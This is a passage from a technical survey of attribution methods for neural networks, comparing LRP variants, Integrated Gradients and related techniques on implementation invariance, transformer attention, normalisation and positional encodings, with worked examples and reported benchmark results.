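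$$\frac{dy}{dx}=\frac{dy}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{dx}.$$

Rescaling $u$ to be ten times as large divides the first factor by ten and multiplies the second by ten.

Sundararajan and colleagues write that this cancellation fails for ratios of finite changes, such as those in DeepLIFT. However, it holds for a single chain, since $\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u}\cdot\frac{\Delta u}{\Delta x}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$ whenever $\Delta u$ and $\Delta x$ are not zero. The problem arises when a step combines several changing quantities, because the method then has to divide their joint effect among them, and the division depends on where the network combines them.

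Their counterexample consists of the networks

$$F=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad G=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1\ge1$, the sums inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If $x_1<1$, neither sum is positive and both networks output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. At $(3,1)$ both output 1, and relative to the baseline $(0,0)$ the methods give:

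| Method | $F$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0 without biases in the denominators | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In $F$, the changes in both features reach the outer ReLU unscaled. The ReLU's input rises from $-1$ to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule multiplies both changes by $\tfrac12$. In $G$, the change in $x_1$ first passes through an inner ReLU with a ratio of $\tfrac23$, and the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1.

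Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that LRP violates the axiom, but whether it does depends on which LRP rule is used. LRP-0 with the biases in its denominators equals gradient times input for every ReLU network, so it gives the same result for $F$ and $G$.

Derivatives are independent of how a function is written only where they exist. The formulas $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ both compute $\max(x_1,x_2)$. At $(1,1)$ the input to each ReLU is zero, and software that uses a slope of 0 there returns the gradient $(1,0)$ for the first formula and $(0,1)$ for the second. The same happens at every point on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients is mathematically undefined along that line, but a program that computes it anyway will give all the credit to $x_1$ with the first formula and to $x_2$ with the second. The leave-one-out score and the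 Shapley value use only the function's outputs, so they are always the same for both formulas.

### A product of three numbers

Language models multiply activations together, which raises the same issue without any ReLU. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP's rule for a product of two factors, which gives each factor half of the relevance. Its example is $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24.

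A computer can start by multiplying the first two numbers or the last two. In $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, then splits the product's 12 into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. In $x_1(x_2x_3)$, it assigns 12 to $x_1$ and 6 to each of the others.

| Method | $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | $x_1(x_2x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split at each product | (6, 6, 12) | (12, 6, 6) |
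| Leave-one-out | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) |

Setting any one feature to zero removes the whole output, so every leave-one-out score is 24. For Integrated Gradients, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ at the point $(2t,3t,4t)$ is $12t^2$. Its average over the line is 4, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x_1$ gives 8. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, for products of powers with a zero baseline, each feature's share of the output is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. Here each exponent is 1, so each feature receives a third.

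The midpoint rule in *DeltaTrace* also depends on the grouping. With a baseline of zero, it gives the same two results as the equal split.

Longer products make the effect more extreme. If a computer multiplies ten features one after another, the equal split gives the last feature half of the output and the first two $\tfrac1{512}$ each. Multiplying in the opposite order reverses the scores. One remedy is to divide relevance in proportion to the number of features in each factor, which gives 8 to each feature in both groupings of the three-number example. This works because it treats the whole product as a single operation. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, applying the rules to larger blocks of the attention calculation.

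To test the problem on real data, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The networks use linear attention, which omits the softmax, so the queries, keys and values combine in a plain matrix product, $QK^{\mathsf T}V$. One network computes $(QK^{\mathsf T})V$ and the other $Q(K^{\mathsf T}V)$. The two networks share weights, compute the same function and classify 85% of the images correctly.

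You and colleagues then measured the average correlation between the two networks' attributions, and between each network's attributions and the leave-one-out scores:

| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 for both |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 for one, −0.07 for the other |

The two maps have a correlation of 0.79, so they are similar but not the same, even though only the order of multiplication differs. Integrated Gradients is invariant to this order but disagrees with the effect of removing pixels even more than AttnLRP does, so invariance alone does not make attributions match leave-one-out scores. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this particular regrouping. You et al. also compare versions of LRP on ordinary transformers, where the treatment of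 the softmax matters as well.

### Which question the steps answer

Supporters of LRP treat its dependence on structure as intentional. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP gives good explanations with very little computation because it uses the network's internal structure and suitable rules. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) accepts that invariance is desirable if one thinks of a network as a function. But it says propagation methods explain predictions "from a message-passing point of view", so the network's structure affects their explanations by design. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe that attributions without invariance may carry information about the architecture. They present this as a reason for the axiom, but someone studying the architecture might want that information.

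The two sides answer different questions. Someone refused a loan wants to know which parts of the application counted against them, and any program with the same outputs would have made the same decision. An engineer who plans to shrink the network needs to know about its parts. In the version of the example network with two cancelling units, deleting $h_4$ alone would change the output from 4 to $-6$. The original network has no such unit, so the difference between the two versions matters to the engineer.

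It is less clear that regrouping a product changes the mechanism in any important sense. In the MNIST networks, each image is a sequence of 196 pixels with 32 numbers per pixel. Computing the two products takes about 2.5 million multiplications if $QK^{\mathsf T}$ is computed first and about 0.4 million if $K^{\mathsf T}V$ is, so a programmer might switch from one order to the other purely for speed. Only the first order produces a table of how strongly each pixel attends to each other pixel, but the table can be calculated from the same weights in either case.

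Whether the two groupings count as one mechanism also depends on how detailed the description is. "The network multiplies three features" fits both groupings, but "the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$" fits only one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that one interpretation can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many interpretations. It therefore proposes calling two interpretations equivalent if the sets of circuits that could implement them are at least approximately equivalent.

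Including every step would avoid the choice, but it would not explain much. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and its physical implementation. A complete trace of the network's calculation is always available as an explanation at the implementation level, and it proves that the input leads to the output, but it is rarely concise or illuminating.

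Even where the order of the steps matters, attributions are a poor way to report it. A reader must already know the rule to tell from the scores $(6,6,12)$ that $x_3$ entered last. Most readers would conclude that $x_3$ mattered twice as much as $x_1$.

Analysts also don't need the chain to study how features combine. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients to its own attributions to measure how much one feature affects the importance of another. For the product of three numbers, this gives $\tfrac83$ to each of the nine ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself, however the multiplication is grouped. The method can also detect interactions that ordinary attributions miss. For exclusive-or with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores whether both features are off or both are on. The pairwise scores show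 that the features cancel each other's effects when both are on.

The designer also partly chooses the chain of layers that a propagation method explains. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) notes that every propagation algorithm defines, explicitly or implicitly, how to split a network into parts. Suppose a network computes $u=x_1+x_2$ and $v=x_1$, and then $y=2u-v$. At $(2,1)$ the output is 4, and the $z^+$ rule assigns the inputs relevances of $(\tfrac83,\tfrac43)$. If the analyst first merges the two linear steps into $y=x_1+2x_2$, the same rule assigns $(2,2)$.

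*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* recommends such merging to remedy the lack of invariance. The analyst rewrites each network in a standard (canonical) form before applying the rules. The usual example is merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer. This removes differences between networks with the same canonical form. But the explanation then describes the steps of the rewritten network, so it is harder to defend as an account of how the original reached its answer.

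### Inserting a transform and its inverse

Rewriting a network can also be useful in itself. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place an invertible transform $T$ and its inverse in front of the network:

$$f(x)=f_L\circ\cdots\circ f_1\circ T^{-1}\circ T(x).$$

The two new layers cancel, so the output stays the same and the network needs no retraining. The analyst then attributes the output to the entries of $T(x)$ instead of those of $x$.

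In the example network, let $T$ replace the two features with their sum $s=x_1+x_2$ and their difference $d=x_1-x_2$, so the input $(2,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 5 to the sum and $-1$ to the difference. These add up to 4, as did the original attributions of $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Neither set of attributions corrects the other, because they concern different features.

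This does not violate implementation invariance, which compares two models under the same explanation setup. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which takes causal relations between features into account, explicitly keeps the causal graph and its relations fixed and varies only the model. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) shows that invariance also holds after a change of basis. If two networks agree on every $x$, they still agree after $T^{-1}$ is placed in front of both, so Integrated Gradients gives them the same attributions.

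LRP can reach the new features from attributions it has already computed. If $T^{-1}$ is linear, so that $x_n=\sum_k B_{nk}z_k$, the relevance of the new feature $z_k$ is

$$R_k=z_k\sum_n B_{nk}\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

The terms $B_{nk}z_k$ sum over $k$ to $x_n$, so the total relevance is unchanged. The ratio is undefined where $x_n$ is zero, so Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

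A single moment of a sound recording means little to a listener, so Vielhaben and colleagues explain predictions about time series in terms of frequencies. They use the Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They first trained a network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 points. Relevance was spread almost evenly over the signal in the time domain, but in the frequency domain, LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input each gave 94% of the positive relevance to the relevant frequencies. This fell to 80% when the signals contained strong noise.

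They also added low-frequency noise to every spoken zero in a set of recorded digits. A network trained on these recordings classified 98% of samples containing the noise as zero, whatever the spoken digit. The relevance over time gave only a faint clue, in the silence before and after the word. Most of the relevance over frequency lay below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

The same method found a problem in a heartbeat classifier that nobody had introduced deliberately. For 44.3% of the test samples, the method assigned the largest relevance to frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal. Cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the peaks instead.

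Kasmi and colleagues attribute predictions to wavelets, short wave-like patterns that each have a position and a scale. The attribution can show where in an image the evidence for a prediction lies and whether it is fine texture or a coarse outline. They measured how much the prediction changed when they added or removed the highest-ranked features. Over four image classifiers, the score for Integrated Gradients averaged 0.373 with wavelets and 0.001 with pixels. On a set of urban sound recordings, however, wavelets scored $-0.075$ and the original method 0.151. The scores are not strictly comparable, since removing a wavelet alters an input differently from removing a pixel, but they give no reason to expect one basis to be best for every kind of data.

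Changing the basis does not require a propagation method. For example, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes methods that mask parts of the frequency spectrum and observe the output. One of these methods needs many runs and often gives noisy maps.

### Turning other models into networks

Some models have no layers. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, rewrite such a model as a network, a step they call neuralization, and then apply LRP. Their main case is k-means, which assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre.

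Let $\mu_c$ be the centre of the assigned cluster and $\mu_k$ the centre of a competitor. The difference between the squared distances from $x$ to the two centres is

$$\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2=2(\mu_c-\mu_k)\cdot x+\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

The squares of $x$ cancel, leaving a weighted sum plus a constant, as in an ordinary linear layer. A second layer takes a smooth minimum over all competing clusters. The result measures how clearly the point belongs to its cluster.

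Suppose the assigned centre is $(0,0)$, the competitors are $(4,0)$ and $(0,6)$, and the point is $(1,1)$. The two linear units compute $-8x_1+16=8$ and $-12x_2+36=24$. The minimum is 8, so $(4,0)$ is the closer competitor, and it differs from the assigned centre only in $x_1$.

Kernel k-means, a variant of k-means that allows curved clusters, can be rewritten as a neural network in two ways that compute the same function. The first layer can compute the squared distance to each data point, or it can have a linear unit for each pair of points from competing clusters. With 100 points in each of two clusters, the first version needs 200 units in that layer and the second needs 10,000. Kauffmann and colleagues chose the second because its linear units are better suited to relevance propagation. LRP is usually defended on the grounds that it explains how the network reached its answer, but that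 defence does not apply here because the original model contains neither chain of layers.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, extend the approach to support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel compares an input with stored examples from two classes. Leaving out a constant, it computes $f=P-N$, where $P$ and $N$ are the weighted similarities to the positive and the negative examples. The sign of $f$ decides the class. Combining the layers of their network gives

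$$g=\frac1\gamma\log\frac PN ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The functions $f$ and $g$ always have the same sign, so they make the same decisions, but their values differ. When $P=0.02$ and $N=0.01$, $f$ is 0.01. When $P=0.8$ and $N=0.4$, $f$ is 0.4, but $g$ is unchanged. Implementation invariance therefore does not require $f$ and $g$ to have the same attributions. Bley and colleagues prefer $g$ because $f$ has peaks and valleys near the stored examples, where its gradient often points away from the decision boundary.

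They tested explanations on 11 datasets by removing features in order of importance and recording how soon the predicted class changed. For support vector machines, their method ranked first or second on eight datasets. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose output changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient, it beat occlusion and sampled Shapley values on nine. The method takes only about as much computation as two evaluations of the original model. On the wine data, it showed that more sugar consistently lowered the predicted quality of salty wines, while a moderate amount was best in less salty ones.

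A further experiment with the support vector machines separated the effects of the method's two steps. Applying gradient times input to $g$ instead of $f$ improved the scores on every dataset, and adding the LRP rules improved them further. Gradient times input depends only on the function, not on its layers, so the first improvement came from explaining a better-behaved function that makes the same decisions. Bley and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value only to $f$, so it is unclear how much of their method's advantage would remain if those methods were applied to $g$ too.

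## Attention, normalisation and gating in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which multiply activations together and divide them by quantities computed from the input. The LRP rules for weighted sums and ReLUs cover neither operation.

### A block as a composition

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. If $X$ holds the vectors, one per row, a block in a typical recent model computes

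$$U=X+\mathrm{Att}(N(X)),\qquad X'=U+\mathrm{FF}(N(U)).$$

Here $N$ is normalisation, $\mathrm{Att}$ is attention and $\mathrm{FF}$ is a feed-forward layer. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer acts on each token's vector separately, with a smooth activation function or a gate between its weighted sums. Adding $X$ and $U$ back in is called a residual connection, and it lets each part compute a change to the vectors instead of replacing them. BERT, an older model often used to classify text, normalises after each addition instead of before each part.

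Each attention head combines its queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ in three steps:

$$Z=\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}(Z),\qquad O=AV .$$

Row $j$ of $A$ holds the attention weights of token $j$, and the entries of $Z$ are the attention logits.

### What goes wrong with gradient times input

If a function is homogeneous of degree $m$, its gradient-times-input attributions sum to $m$ times its output, by Euler's identity, so they sum to the output only if $m=1$.

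Normalisation has degree zero. Suppose it divides a vector by its length, which turns $(3,4)$ into $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The gradient of the first output is $(0.128,\,-0.096)$, and multiplying by the input gives the shares $(0.384,\,-0.384)$, which cancel. Real models add a small stabiliser $\varepsilon$ to the variance $v$ so that they never divide by zero. Differentiating $kx/\sqrt{k^2v+\varepsilon}$ with respect to $k$ at $k=1$ shows that the shares then add up to

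$$\frac{\varepsilon}{v+\varepsilon}$$

of the output. With $v=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, about a thousandth of one percent survives. Many models normalise once more just before they compute the logits of the next token, so nearly the whole total disappears at the start of the backward pass.

A product of two activations has degree two, so its shares add up to twice the output. Without the softmax, attention would multiply three quantities that each depend on the same tokens, and the shares would add up to three times the output.

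Smooth activation functions have no fixed degree. GELU, for example, is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At $z=-1$ its output is $-0.159$, but gradient times input gives $+0.083$, which has the wrong sign.

The usual repair changes the backward pass so that each step has degree one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list a rule for each kind of step. In this table, square brackets mark frozen factors:

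| Step | Formula for the backward pass | What gets no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $(x-\mathrm{mean})/[\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}]$ | Effects on the denominator |
| GELU | $z\,[\Phi(z)]$ | Effects on the factor $\Phi(z)$ |
| Attention | $[A]\,V$ | Queries and keys |
| Gate | $\tfrac12\,u\,g+\tfrac12\,[u\,g]$ | Neither factor is left out |

All four formulas leave the forward pass unchanged. The rule for gates halves the derivative, which corrects the doubling and splits the credit equally between the two factors. Golden's detached Jacobian instead assigns all the credit to one factor.

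Freezing a denominator makes the shares sum to the output again, but it leaves out the effect that inputs have through the denominator. In the example with $(3,4)$, the first output now has the shares $(0.6,\,0)$. Yet setting the second entry to zero would raise that output from 0.6 to 1, because the vector's length would fall from 5 to 3.

### Two ways to treat attention

In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed freezing the attention weights and the denominators of normalisation. You and colleagues call this method CP-LRP. With the weights frozen, attention is a weighted sum of values, and the ordinary LRP rule applies:

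$$R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}} .$$

Here token $i$ supplies the value, token $j$ receives it, and $p$ indexes the entries of the vector. The attention weights receive no attribution, so the queries and keys receive none either.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also credits the weights. It gives half of the relevance of each product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ to each factor:

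$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}},\qquad R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}} .$$

The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the attention logits:

$$R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_{i'}R_{A_{ji'}}\Big).$$

The formula follows from writing the relevance of each weight as the weight times a factor, $R_{A_{ji}}=A_{ji}c_{ji}$. The derivative of $A_{ji'}$ with respect to $Z_{ji}$ is $A_{ji}(1-A_{ji})$ if $i'=i$ and $-A_{ji'}A_{ji}$ otherwise. By the chain rule, summing $c_{ji'}$ times these derivatives over $i'$ gives the expression in brackets. Multiplying that by $Z_{ji}$ gives gradient times input.

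Finally, AttnLRP splits the relevance of each logit between the query and the key:

$$R_{Q_{jr}}=\sum_i\frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}}{2\sqrt{d_k}\,Z_{ji}}\,R_{Z_{ji}},\qquad R_{K_{ir}}=\sum_j\frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}}{2\sqrt{d_k}\,Z_{ji}}\,R_{Z_{ji}} .$$

In practice, all the denominators also contain a small stabilising constant.

To compare the two methods, take one token that attends to two others, with single numbers as values. The logits are $\ln 3\approx1.10$ and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With values of 4 and 12, the output is $3+3=6$. If the relevance of the output is also 6, the methods give:

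| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 3 | 3 |
| AttnLRP, values | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AttnLRP, logits | −0.82 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | −6 | 2 |

The leave-one-out scores come from masking a token, which shifts its softmax weight to the remaining tokens. Masking the first token moves all the attention to the second and raises the output to 12, an effect that is missed when the attention weights are frozen.

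In general, masking token $i$ lowers the output of a single head by

$$\frac{A_i\,(V_i-O)}{1-A_i},\qquad\text{while AttnLRP gives its logit}\qquad \tfrac12\,Z_i\,A_i\,(V_i-O).$$

Both formulas contain $A_i(V_i-O)$, the rate at which the output changes as attention shifts towards token $i$. But AttnLRP multiplies this rate by half the logit, which treats a logit of zero as the token's absence, whereas masking a token sets its logit to minus infinity. The size of a logit also has no meaning on its own, because adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the example, adding 1 to both would change the logits' shares from $(-0.82,\,0)$ to $(-1.57,\,0.75)$.

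The AttnLRP shares in the table add up to 2.18 instead of 6. The missing 3.82 belongs to the constant term in the Taylor expansion of the softmax, so the rules conserve relevance only if that constant counts as an input.

### Which rule agrees with leave-one-out scores

You et al. compared the methods on two 12-layer versions of BERT, one classifying sentences from the sentiment dataset SST and the other longer film reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with the attributions.

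They also removed tokens in order of relevance, either most relevant first or least relevant first. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the scores from the two orders. For IMDB, they removed tokens in groups of 16 to save time.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
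| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the values. Freezing the weights clearly improved the correlation with leave-one-out scores on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that tokens in longer texts may be more correlated with one another. The leave-one-out scores themselves produced a smaller gap than either version of LRP on both datasets, so a high correlation with them does not guarantee a good ranking for removing many tokens.

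You et al. then froze the weights in only some layers and used AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, freezing them in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing them everywhere, while freezing them in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. The best single layer to freeze was the tenth, at 0.32. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

The correlations on IMDB do not fit that conclusion well. Freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, and freezing only the last two lowered it to 0.20, below AttnLRP's 0.25. Freezing the later layers did improve the gap on IMDB, from 6.36 to 6.67 with the last two alone. The best layers to freeze therefore depend on both the dataset and the measure.

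You et al. give two reasons why the softmax rule errs. The first is that softmax produces even attention weights by default when the logits are equal, so LRP spreads relevance evenly although the input has supplied no evidence. This cannot explain why freezing the attention weights works better. When all the logits are zero, AttnLRP's formula assigns them no relevance, so any even spread comes through the values, and the frozen rule assigns relevance to those too.

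The other reason is more convincing. When the logits are large but similar, attention looks flat, yet removing one token may have a large effect that the slope at the current logits cannot predict. The formulas for a single head show the same problem.

### Position as part of the input

The order of the words also matters, and transformers represent it separately from the words. Some add a position vector to each token's embedding. Others, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If $\rho_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

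$$(\rho_i\,q)\cdot(\rho_j\,k)=q\cdot(\rho_{j-i}\,k),$$

so each attention logit depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on their absolute positions.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, note that earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave positions no relevance. Their method treats each input as a token paired with its position. Where the two vectors are added, the ordinary rule for sums splits the relevance between them. If the token contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 8 divides into 6 for the token and 2 for the position, and a method that reports only the token's share omits the 2.

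The same rule applies to sinusoidal encodings, which compute the position vector from sines and cosines, with the computed numbers treated as fixed inputs. For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and assign it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This requires a method such as AttnLRP, because freezing the attention weights would leave no relevance for the queries and keys, and so none for rotary positions.

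In tests with Llama 2 7B on IMDB, the method did better than AttnLRP on all four measures of how predictions changed as tokens were added or removed. One error measure fell from 7.63 to 6.52. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the positional scores alone did slightly better than AttnLRP (0.374 against 0.365, where higher is better), and the two kinds of score together reached 0.377.

The method also marked objects in photographs somewhat more accurately. With the largest of three image transformers, the average overlap between the map and the object rose from 50.1% to 51.4%. However, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of the six comparisons in which the most relevant patches were removed first.

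Much of the improvement depends on how Bakish and colleagues combine the scores. They collect positional relevance separately in each layer and add only the positive entries, so the final scores no longer sum to the output. Without this step, the Llama 2 results were worse than AttnLRP's on three of the four measures. The combined score also mixes a word's contribution with that of its position in the sentence, which an analyst may want to keep separate.

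### A rule for every operation

Software that assigns LRP rules to whole modules must be changed for each new transformer design. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its method, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that software already builds for backpropagation.

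This graph omits some of the numbers that LRP needs. The derivative of $a+b$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software discards $a$ and $b$ after the forward pass, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. When an operation's values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones its rule and follows the graph towards the inputs until it finds a stored activation. It recomputes the missing values from there, applies the postponed rule, and passes the relevance down through the operations it had skipped.

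Across 15 models for text, images and audio, DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in their graphs. The exception was in Wav2Vec2, a speech model. But coverage only shows that a rule exists for each operation. For additions, Lee and colleagues divide relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the terms:

$$R_a=\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R,\qquad R_b=\frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R .$$

Suppose a residual connection carries 6 and attention adds $-2$. If the sum has a relevance of 4, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to absolute values gives 3 to the residual connection and 1 to attention, although attention lowered the result. Dividing in proportion to the signed terms would give 6 and $-2$. Rules for single operations also make attributions depend on how a programmer groups the operations, such as whether a product of three numbers is computed as $(ab)c$ or $a(bc)$.

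Lee and colleagues compared DynamicLRP with AttnLRP by removing features in order of relevance and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better:

| Model and data | AttnLRP | DynamicLRP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IMDB | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia | 3.16 | 2.59 |

AttnLRP's lead on Llama has been attributed to its sharper peaks, but the test uses only the order of the features, so sharper peaks alone would not change the result.

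DynamicLRP did better when BERT had to find the answer to a question in a passage. In 98.6% of cases, its top-ranked token was within the answer BERT chose, compared with 80.5% for AttnLRP.

### Attributing the parts of a layer separately

Integrated Gradients needs only derivatives, so it requires no special rules for products or softmax. An analyst can also apply it to each part of a layer and combine the results. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tests how well the combined results reproduce the attribution for the whole layer.

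They first measured how much each token contributed to the output of each attention head, then how much each head contributed to the token's vector in the next layer. Integrated Gradients explains a single number, so they used the length of the change in the output vector from its baseline value. They scaled the contributions to add up to 1 and combined them by

$$C_{ij}=\sum_h C^{\mathrm{att}}_{ijh}\,C^{\mathrm{mlp}}_{hj},$$

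where $C_{ij}$ is the share of input token $i$ in output token $j$, and $h$ runs over the heads. The second factor covers the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward part. The combined shares also add up to 1, but they need not match those from applying Integrated Gradients to the whole layer at once.

In tests with BERT on 1,700 sentences, the best combination differed from the whole-layer result by an average distance of 0.769 when the whole-layer baseline was zero. Moving 54% of the credit from one token to another would produce the same distance. When every token's baseline was the vector of the token whose output was under study, the distance was 0.214, equivalent to moving about 15% of the credit. These distances do not show that one baseline is better, because each is measured from a different whole-layer result.

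The residual connection probably explains much of the difference. The combined calculation traces only what passes through the heads and holds the residual vector fixed. The whole-layer calculation includes the change in that vector when the baseline is zero, but the vector does not change when the baseline is the output token's own vector. When Suzuki and colleagues added an estimate of the token's own share back to that reference, the smallest distance rose to 0.784.

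Even without a residual connection, the parts would compose only approximately, for the same reason that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule differs from Integrated Gradients in networks with several nonlinear layers.

### Residual layers as a sum over paths

Residual connections let information skip any layer, so an input can reach the output by many routes. Suppose two residual layers add $F_1x$ and $F_2u$ to their inputs, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are matrices. Then

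$$(I+F_2)(I+F_1)\,x=x+F_1x+F_2x+F_2F_1x .$$

The four terms correspond to four paths, which skip both layers, use only the first, use only the second, or use both. With $L$ residual layers, there are $2^L$ paths. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 such layers, since each block has one for attention and one for the feed-forward part. It therefore has $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ paths, without counting attention heads separately.

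Real layers are nonlinear, so their outputs do not divide as neatly among paths. Suppose $x=1$, the first layer adds $2x$, and the second adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-2)$ to its input $u$. Then $u=3$, so the second layer adds 1 and the output is 4. It would have added 0 if $u$ had been only the 1 that skipped the first layer or only the 2 that the first layer added.

Freezing the ReLU in its "on" state makes the expansion possible. The paths then contribute:

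| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Skips both layers | 1 |
| First layer only | 2 |
| Second layer only | 1 |
| Both layers | 2 |
| Constant from the second layer | −2 |

These add up to 4. The paths through the first layer contribute 4, but removing that layer would lower the output by only 3, because the ReLU would switch off. Path scores therefore depend on the frozen factors, just as token scores do.

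The backward pass computes the sum over all paths without listing them. It starts with the coefficients of the chosen output and multiplies them by $I+J_L$, then $I+J_{L-1}$, and so on, where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of layer $\ell$ under the chosen rules. Stopping at an internal component and multiplying its activation by the coefficients computed up to that point gives the total for all paths through that component. To score a single path, the analyst uses only $J_\ell$ for each layer on the path and only $I$ for each layer the path skips.

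### Scoring components inside the model

Researchers who study how language models work often want to know which attention heads or feed-forward layers produced an answer. The direct test is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt and measures the change in the output. Testing every component this way takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by

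$$\big(n(x_{\mathrm{patch}})-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n},$$

where $n$ is the component's activation and $\mathcal L$ is the chosen output score. RelP keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficients that LRP passes back.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two estimates against activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. A typical prompt is "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two people. The score is the difference between the logits of the two names.

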